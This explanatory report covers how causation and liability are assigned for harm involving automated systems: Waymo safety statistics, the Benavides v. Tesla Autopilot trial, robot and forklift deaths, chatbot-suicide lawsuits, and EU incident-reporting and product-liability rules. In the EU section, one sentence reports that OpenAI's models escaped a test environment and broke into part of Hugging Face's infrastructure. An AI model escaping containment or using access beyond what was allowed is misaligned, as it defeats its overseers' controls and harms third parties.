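Waymo's robotaxis allow a cleaner comparison because they have no human driver on board. Unlike its competitors, the company also publishes its mileage. Researchers have compared its robotaxis with human drivers mainly by counting every crash involving a Waymo car and by counting insurance claims.

Teoh and colleagues compared crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars with crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, but Waymo had to report almost any contact. To make the two comparable, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each Waymo crash to the police, ignoring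 the cost of the car's sensors, and at least two of them had to agree.

That judgement decides the result, as a calculation from their figures shows. People had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the study sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Crashes a person would report, or might | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
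| Only crashes a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is a bad comparison because human drivers rarely report minor damage, such as a scratched bumper, to the police. Teoh and colleagues used the second row, which is more cautious than the third because it includes the doubtful cases. That row gives a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The difference varied by city, from 76% lower for Waymo in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that was based on only two crashes.

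Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's own data page, covers far more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which involve less judgement about what a person would have reported. Waymo adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

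Injury figures also depend on how many people are in the car. In nearly half of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human drivers' crashes, the Waymo car was empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Having fewer people in danger is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Airbag deployments provide a check on the injury figures because Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Deployments show a similar reduction.

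### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, led the first study of Waymo's liability claims. People make liability claims against the insurance of the party they hold responsible. If a driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo car, the claim would normally go to that driver's insurer and not count against Waymo. Liability claims therefore reflect fault more closely than crash counts do.

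In a study covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated cars, reports that a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people in newer cars, many of which have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo employees helped write both studies.

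The table shows the claims studies alongside the crash counts. The intervals for Waymo's own figures are approximate and calculated from its crash totals. They allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human crash rates.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | What counts | Waymo and human rates per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues (IIHS) | 50 million | Crashes a person would report, or might | 1.28 and 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
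| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, first study | 3.8 million | Property-damage claims | – | 76% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, second study | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | – | 88% |
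| Swiss Re and Waymo, second study | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | – | 92% |

Only the first row comes from researchers outside Waymo and its partners, and they relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes. Waymo does not report a separate rate for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

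### Involvement or fault

Waymo's cars do better than human drivers whether researchers count involvement or fault, but the size of the difference probably depends on which they count. The table alone can't show this, because its rows also differ in severity, dates and the human drivers used for comparison. Rear-end crashes in the IIHS study are a better test because the miles and the human data are the same. Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle in front was 91% lower than the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower. The 40% difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03.

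A careful car can nearly always avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but can do much less about the one behind. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Their rate is 48% lower than the human rate, whereas the rate of injury crashes at intersections is 96% lower. As Waymo avoids more of the crashes it could cause, a growing share of the remaining crashes will be ones in which someone else hits its cars.

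Accounting for fault would also make Waymo's record look better across all crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the primary contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five, or at most 0.20 per million miles. They did not make the same judgement for human drivers, but in NHTSA's old survey, 52% of the drivers involved were assigned the critical reason. If a similar share of drivers in the IIHS data were the primary contributors, the human rate would be about 2.1 per million miles and Waymo's would be at least 90% lower. This estimate is rough because it combines different crashes and different definitions, but it is close to the results from insurance claims.

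Judgements about fault depend on who describes the crash. Jang used a language model to classify whether the automated car had struck the other vehicle, based only on the physical contact described in the companies' narratives. Separate data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed their accounts. Researchers at IIHS read the same kind of narratives, so their judgements about the primary contributor could have a similar bias. Insurance claims avoid this problem, but people don't always file them, and a company may settle a claim to avoid publicity.

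There is little sign so far that automated cars brake abruptly and cause people to run into them, a problem that a count based on fault could miss. Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers' cars. Jang also found that automated cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact. In reasonably severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95% interval 5 to 23), while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

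For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, involvement is the better measure because residents care about the total number of injuries, including those from crashes that a human driver causes but a more defensive car could have avoided. Counting involvement also leaves less room for the company's account to affect the result. Waymo's count still has a causal boundary, since it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car in order to match police records. If a robotaxi swerves and forces two other cars to collide, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but the crash will not appear in the comparison with human drivers.

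## Dividing fault in a US product liability trial: Benavides v. Tesla

A US jury can divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer, while researchers who give each crash one critical reason have to choose between the driver and the machine. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Those percentages determined how much Tesla had to pay for the victims' losses, but they do not measure how much its software contributed to the death.

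### What the injured person has to prove

Product liability is mostly state law, which federal courts apply when they hear these cases. Before the trial, Beth Bloom, a judge at the federal district court for southern Florida, set out the state's requirements in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The claimant must show that the defendant produced the product, that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect was a proximate cause of an injury.

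Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. A product can therefore be defective even if it works exactly as its engineers intended.

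The claimant must also prove that the injury would not have happened without the defect, and that the defect was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in causing it. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must rule for the defendant.

A but-for cause can still fall outside the scope of liability if a later human act breaks the causal chain. The usual test is whether the manufacturer should have foreseen that act. If a company sells a saw without a guard and a tired worker's hand slips, the chain holds, because the company should expect some workers to be tired. If the worker attacks a colleague with the saw, the chain almost certainly breaks. Hart and Honoré's test does not depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the act.

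When several parties are responsible, comparative fault divides compensatory damages, the money that covers the victim's losses, according to each party's share of the fault. A manufacturer with 30% of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $300,000. Injured people who share the fault have their award reduced by their own percentage of fault, and in many states they get nothing if they were mostly to blame.

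### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Autopilot continued to steer.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

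According to Bloom's order, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched off with a visual alert, for no recorded reason. McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone." He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds of driving at 62 mph.

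Researchers on NHTSA's old crash survey would almost certainly have assigned the critical reason to McGee, as a recognition error. NHTSA's later 30-second rule would have covered the crash because Autopilot was engaged until just before impact. A jury had to decide whether a defect in the car was also a legal cause.

### The alleged defects

Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the claims about design and warnings to continue (Fortune, 2025). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists the three missing features on which the plaintiffs based their design claim. The table gives both sides' arguments about each feature.

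| Missing feature | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Without Autopilot, McGee would probably have paid more attention | He could have dropped his phone and crashed in any car |
| A camera to check the driver's attention | It would have noticed quickly that he was not watching the road | His hands were on the wheel, and more monitoring would not have stopped a reckless driver |
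| Automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane | The car had detected the Tahoe in time to brake or warn him | No car sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash, and such braking would cause false alarms |

The best evidence that Tesla could have foreseen McGee's conduct came from his car, where Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned it. He often got around a lockout by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. He had been locked out once on the trip that ended in the crash and was one warning chime away from a second lockout. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction specialist who testified for the plaintiffs, said Tesla could have disabled the steering feature for a week after three lockouts.

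Tesla could also have geofenced its steering feature, restricting it by location. The manual said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already geofenced its own system.

It was harder to prove that any of these changes would have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars without Autopilot. McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew the car would not stop for stop signs and that watching the road was his job, but he also believed it would stop for a parked car.

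After the Tempe crash, Uber could rerun its software to see whether a newer version would have saved Elaine Herzberg, but no similar test can show whether McGee would still have reached for his phone without the defects. Bloom nevertheless let the jury decide, because the plaintiffs had to show only that the defects were probably a substantial factor, not rule out every other possibility. This was a fair application of the standard, though there was little evidence about what McGee would have done.

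The claim about warnings had a different weakness, which was that McGee had not read the manual. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning usually can't be the proximate cause of an injury if the user never read it, since the user probably wouldn't have read a better one either. The plaintiffs replied that the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen and that the car's own alerts were inadequate.

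In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that McGee received an audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the impact. But by the timings in Bloom's order, the alert that cruise control would not brake came 66 seconds before the impact, and the order mentions only one later alert, when Autopilot switched itself off.

### Tesla's case against the driver

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had pressed the accelerator, exceeded the speed limit and taken his eyes off a road he knew well. The experts on both sides agreed that in the last five seconds before the crash, he was in a better position than Tesla to prevent it.

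This argument had worked before. The jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver in that case had been drinking. Benavides, by contrast, was a bystander who had never agreed to Tesla's terms or ignored its alerts.

NHTSA's survey assigns the critical reason for a crash to the last person who could have prevented it, but that person is not necessarily the only proximate cause in law. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained that an act can be a proximate cause without being the exclusive or even the primary cause. If Autopilot made drivers complacent, as the plaintiffs' experts believed, then McGee's inattention was partly a result of the design rather than an independent later event.

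Tesla's evidence about the technology of the time was stronger, at least against the claim about braking. Its expert tested three other 2019 models, by Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. Bloom excluded his tests in daylight at 25 mph as too unlike the crash, but allowed the ones at night and at about 60 mph. Tesla said none of the cars could have avoided the collision. However, the expert had left their driver-assistance systems off, which would match the crash only if pressing the accelerator had disabled the relevant parts of Autopilot. The two sides disputed whether it had. The tests were also irrelevant to geofencing, which would have prevented Autopilot from being used on that road.

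The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argued that if a company that offers one safety feature becomes liable for not offering three more, it may decide to offer none. This is a reasonable concern, particularly if driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes. But the risk-utility test compares Autopilot with a safer version of Autopilot, not with having no driver assistance. A company could meet the test by restricting where drivers can use a feature instead of withdrawing it.

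### The verdict and the money

After about seven hours, the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

The jury awarded $329 million in total, CBT News reported. Tesla had to pay all $200 million of the punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The table draws on that report, Tesla's motion, and a figure for the estate from Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication.

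| Part of the award | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | About $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

Tesla therefore owed about 74% of the damages, though it bore a third of the responsibility. McGee was not a party to the trial, so the judgment did not order him to pay the remaining $86 million.

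The percentages may also affect the punitive damages. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit these to three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce its total bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times everyone's compensatory damages, or about $387 million, which would put the $200 million award within the limit.

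### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Electrek reported that Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending in its latest update, from July.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla in the appeal, argues in its statement *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This argument is not convincing by itself, because a company can act recklessly and still have a smaller share of the responsibility than a driver who acted even worse.

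Tesla has a better argument based on Tesla v. Banner, an earlier Autopilot case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025. Tesla says the evidence there was materially identical. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, it could cancel the $200 million in punitive damages and still uphold the finding that a defect helped to cause the crash.

Tesla also argues that it should get a new trial if the evidence was insufficient for even one of the plaintiffs' theories, because nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted. That uncertainty also limits what an engineer can learn from the verdict. The jury might have blamed the lack of geofencing, the weak monitoring, the braking, the warnings or some combination of them, and each would need a different remedy.

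### Why 33% is not a measure of causation

The crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road. If the jury was right about the defect, a better design would probably have prevented it too. McGee's inattention and the defect would then both be but-for causes, since removing either one would have saved Benavides's life. The jury therefore could not have calculated its split of about two-thirds and one-third by asking how much of the crash each party caused.

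Suppose that McGee had suffered a sudden heart attack instead of reaching for his phone, and the car had followed the same path. His failure to brake would have been just as necessary to the crash, but a jury would probably have assigned him no fault. Or suppose that Tesla's engineers had warned their managers about this junction. Tesla's share of the fault would probably have risen, even though the warning would not have changed how the car moved.

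A jury's division of fault can partly reflect causation. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, advises juries to consider the strength of the causal connection as well as the nature of each party's conduct. A jury may therefore give a smaller share to a party whose carelessness only slightly raised the risk. But jurors have no unit for measuring causal strength, and they have to combine it with a moral judgement.

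The comparison is especially awkward here because a strict liability claim concerns whether the product was defective, not whether the manufacturer behaved unreasonably. The jury therefore had to weigh a defective design against the driver's carelessness.

Tesla argued in its motion that McGee's share should have been much closer to 100%. No measurement could settle that dispute, and another jury could reasonably have assigned Tesla 20% or 50% on the same facts. Tesla's one-third share therefore doesn't justify counting the crash as a third of a death by automation, or concluding that a safer Autopilot would prevent one in three such crashes.

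### Robots and employers who cannot be sued

The verdict form included a share of fault for McGee although he was not a defendant. In lawsuits over factory robots, the employer may be missing from the case altogether, even when its procedures mattered most. Workers' compensation pays injured employees regardless of fault, and in return they usually lose the right to sue their employer, with exceptions such as deliberate injury. They can still sue other companies, so claims go to robot makers and integrators.

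This happened after the death of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car parts plant in Michigan. Her husband alleged that a robot unexpectedly entered the cell where she was working and crushed her head. Safety investigators found that her employer had not been using lockout, a procedure in which workers shut off a machine's power and lock it off before maintenance. They fined the employer $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing, a trade publication.

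The lawsuit named FANUC, Nachi, Lincoln Electric, Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* reports that the employer, Ventra Ionia, was not a party. Someone who saw only the case title, Holbrook v. Prodomax, would connect the death with a company that builds automated production lines, while someone who read only the safety investigation would connect it with the employer's failure to lock off the power.

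The main rulings reported in the case did not resolve that choice. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* reports that the judge released one robot maker in August 2019 because none of its machines was involved in the accident. This was a simple ruling on factual cause. In September 2021, he released Flex-N-Gate because state law barred the negligence claims against it. Neither decision compared the robot's behaviour with the missing lockout.

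The 2021 decision also treated software as a product. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) notes that most courts had declined to do so and that the ruling may be an outlier. The question matters for robots because a robot cell can have sound machinery but a dangerous program. If the program is not a product, an injured worker may have to prove that the programmer was careless rather than that the program was defective.

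### The forklift death in court

The man who died at the bottling plant was an employee, so Washington's workers' compensation law would normally bar his family from suing the plant. They could instead sue the manufacturer of the laser-guided vehicle, arguing that the automatic restart and the gap in the sensor field were design defects. Washington and Florida use broadly similar tests for defective design.

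The evidence of factual cause would be stronger than in Benavides, because a compulsory manual reset would have kept the vehicle still regardless of what the man was thinking. The manufacturer could reply that its manual and the sticker on the vehicle warned against what he did. A jury would then have to decide whether it was foreseeable that a worker would reach for plastic without pressing the emergency stop. It probably was, because clearing debris was routine there.

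The employer's share would depend on the state. Florida lets a jury assign fault to an employer who is immune from the lawsuit. Washington's statute on dividing fault excludes employers protected by workers' compensation. Suppose a jury would have assigned 50% to the employer, 30% to the manufacturer and 20% to the worker. If it must leave out the employer and keeps the other two in the same proportion, the manufacturer's share doubles:

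| | Employer included | Employer excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 50% | – |
| Manufacturer | 30% | 60% |
| Worker | 20% | 40% |
| Manufacturer's payment on a $1 million loss | $300,000 | $600,000 |

The forklift and the death are the same in both columns. Anyone who used such percentages to compare how dangerous machines are in different states would therefore partly be comparing the states' rules on immunity.

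### Suicides after chatbot use

When a person dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the final act is the victim's own. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions when the defendant had a duty to prevent it, as a hospital or jail may, or when the defendant's wrongdoing left the person unable to control their actions.

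In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. At that stage a judge must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the chatbot caused the boy's death. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the case and several others.

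The parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT sued OpenAI over his death in a California state court in August 2025. In its response that November, OpenAI attributed the harm to his misuse of the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Like Tesla, OpenAI pointed to its warnings and blamed the user for ignoring them.

Under Hart and Honoré's theory, a suicide does not always break the causal chain, because the act of a child in a mental health crisis may not be free and informed. The families also allege that the chatbot influenced the decision. If a jury believed that, the suicide would not be an independent event that displaced the earlier cause, just as McGee's inattention was not independent if Autopilot had encouraged it. The families' case could also be stronger if the suicide was foreseeable, particularly if a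 company's own systems had flagged a user as at risk.

The but-for test is the harder problem. Conversation records may show exactly what a chatbot produced, which is better evidence than anyone had about McGee's thoughts, but they can't show whether the person would have survived without the chatbot conversations. Suicide usually has several contributing factors, and someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. A court would need evidence about the person's condition before and during the conversations, as well as proof that some responses were dangerous.

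### What a settlement leaves unknown

In September 2026, Tesla settled another Autopilot lawsuit before it reached a jury. The case concerned a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

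A settlement ends a dispute without requiring a judge or jury to decide whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm or how to divide the fault. Even the amount would be weak evidence on these questions. A company that expects a 20% chance of losing $100 million might sensibly pay up to $20 million, plus the legal fees it would save, even if it believes it did nothing wrong. It might pay more to keep embarrassing documents out of court, and a family might accept less to avoid years of appeals.

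Settlements also make verdicts unrepresentative. Companies have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach juries would more often be those in which the driver or user looks most to blame. Tesla's win in the case involving a driver who had been drinking fits this pattern, but its loss in Benavides does not. With so few verdicts, the share against manufacturers is a poor guide to how often their automation is a cause of death.

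## European Union rules on reporting harm and on paying for it

In Benavides, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect in the car was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. Two European Union laws require less proof of cause. The AI Act makes companies report harm while its cause is still uncertain, so that regulators get early warning of dangerous systems. The Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a cause, because an injured person may be unable to find out what happened inside a complex product.

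### What companies have to report

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which came out for consultation in September 2025, gives the legal definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

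- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The OECD's definition of an AI incident has the same phrase, and the Commission wants the two schemes to match where possible.

Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a breach of the law that affects people in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It therefore has to make a provisional judgement about cause, whereas a car maker applying NHTSA's 30-second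 rule mainly has to check whether the automation was on.

The Commission proposes a but-for test for that judgement. The incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The words "in its concrete form" make the test easier to meet. If a patient dies in March because of a wrong analysis, her death counts even if her disease would otherwise have killed her in the winter.

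In the Commission's first example of an indirect cause, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis or treatment decision as a result, and the patient suffers harm. The system is still a cause even though the doctor acted after it. Hart and Honoré would probably agree, because the doctor's decision was voluntary but not informed.

The draft leaves out harm that results from "unexpected errors" by users. A doctor who trusts a wrong analysis is using the software much as its makers intended, unlike one who opens the wrong patient's file. It is harder to classify a tired doctor who approves 200 analyses in a shift without looking at the images. The provider might call that an unexpected error, but the research the NTSB relied on after the Tempe crash suggests it is quite predictable.

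The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the definition's terms are vague, and the draft doesn't clear up all of them. One passage describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but another includes misclassifications of any kind among its examples. If diagnostic software misses one tumour in 20, as its documentation states, each miss is a misclassification even though the software is performing as expected.

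### When the reporting duty begins

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The draft came out almost eight weeks late, and the consultation on it closed that November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). When the Commission later proposed amendments to the Act, it listed the guidance as still in preparation. It does not seem to have published a final version since.

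The start date is more confusing. Providers were due to begin reporting on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts.

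The omnibus did not change the date for Article 73. *Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the provision, still gives 2 August 2026. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties that the EU was delaying. The two accounts are compatible because the duty has formally applied since August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that put a system in that class are not yet in force. A company that sells recruitment software therefore probably has nothing to report before December 2027.

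Even then, many systems will be exempt from the duty. A high-risk system that reached the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and later copies of the same model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Companies with the most powerful general-purpose AI models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the omnibus did not delay that duty, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

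### Which products and losses the directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody shows that it was careless. The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed outside any business. This settles the question that arose in Holbrook v. Prodomax, but only for the EU. The definition of AI does not affect liability under the directive, since the same rules apply to neural networks, rule-based programs and household appliances.

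The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises, applied to products from "after 9 December 2026", and the old rules applied only to products from before that date, so neither law covered products from 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap by changing the phrase to "after 8 December 2026".

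Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and Austria will almost certainly be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that parliament had not yet received a government bill. Until Austria passes its new law, its courts will have to apply the existing law to new products, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

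A claimant can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also does not cover money lost without any of these harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not for money that the agent loses. The Commission's draft lists a loan refusal based on a faulty credit score as an example of indirect harm, but the applicant could not claim for it under the directive. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, but some Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament still support it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI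 liability rules*.

### What a court can presume

The claimant still begins with the burden of proving the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.

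The directive then allows several presumptions. The table's last column gives invented examples of how a maker of scan-reading software might rebut each one.

| The court presumes | If the claimant shows that | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Other evidence that the software was safe |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Proof that the software did comply |
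| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Records that trace the fault to the hospital's scanner |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Logs showing that the doctor never opened the analysis |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or link is likely | Evidence that the tumour was already untreatable |

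The last presumption matters most for AI. To trigger it, the claimant must show complexity and also that the defect or the causal link is likely. This is a lower standard than some national courts normally apply. A German judge, for example, usually has to be convinced that a fact is true. The change would matter less in Florida, where "more likely than not" is already the ordinary standard.

Presuming a defect isn't always enough for the court to presume that the defect caused the damage. If a company withholds its test results, the court presumes that the software is defective but may not know in what way. It then can't easily decide whether the damage is typical of the defect, so the claimant may need the last presumption to establish the causal link. The directive also doesn't specify how strong the manufacturer's evidence must be to rebut a presumption.

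A manufacturer can escape liability for a defective product if it proves, for example, that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The first defence is not available for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls. If an update makes a program miss tumours it used to find, the company can't argue that the program worked when the hospital bought it. The same applies if the company fails to supply an update that the software needs to stay safe.

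### When a doctor, driver or victim also contributed

A third party often helps to cause the damage, but under the directive, that party's act or omission does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defect and a doctor's carelessness together cause a loss of €1 million, the manufacturer owes the patient the full amount. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. The patient can also sue the hospital directly if national law allows it.

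However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly to blame. For example, a patient who ignored three letters asking her to come back for another scan might get less than one who kept every appointment.

The Benavides verdict shows how much difference the rule about third parties can make. With a third of the responsibility, Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. The driver was a third party in relation to the people his car hit. Under the European rule, Tesla would have owed them the full $129 million and could have tried to recover some of it from him. Neither the facts of the crash nor the jury's view of the driver would need to change for Tesla's compensation bill to triple. (The $200 million in punitive damages is a separate matter, because the directive provides only for compensation.)

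### A missed tumour under both laws

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read chest scans. The software marks a scan as clear although a tumour is visible, and a doctor relies on that result and sends the patient home. By the time another doctor finds the tumour, it is too late to treat it, and the patient dies.

This is the Commission's example with a few details added. It passes the draft's but-for test if earlier treatment would probably have saved the patient or prolonged her life. The provider doesn't have to decide whether the doctor should have noticed the tumour. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a law firm's briefing, treats such a case as reportable and takes it as a sign that the Commission envisions a broad reporting duty.

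But software for diagnosing patients is normally a medical device, and the AI Act requires providers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, as the draft explains in a later section. So the Commission's leading example would usually not be reportable under the article it illustrates. The manufacturer would report the death under the EU's medical device rules, which also count some user errors as incidents if the design of the device encouraged them. The AI Act would require a report if, for instance, the software missed tumours much more often in one ethnic group, and did so on a large scale.

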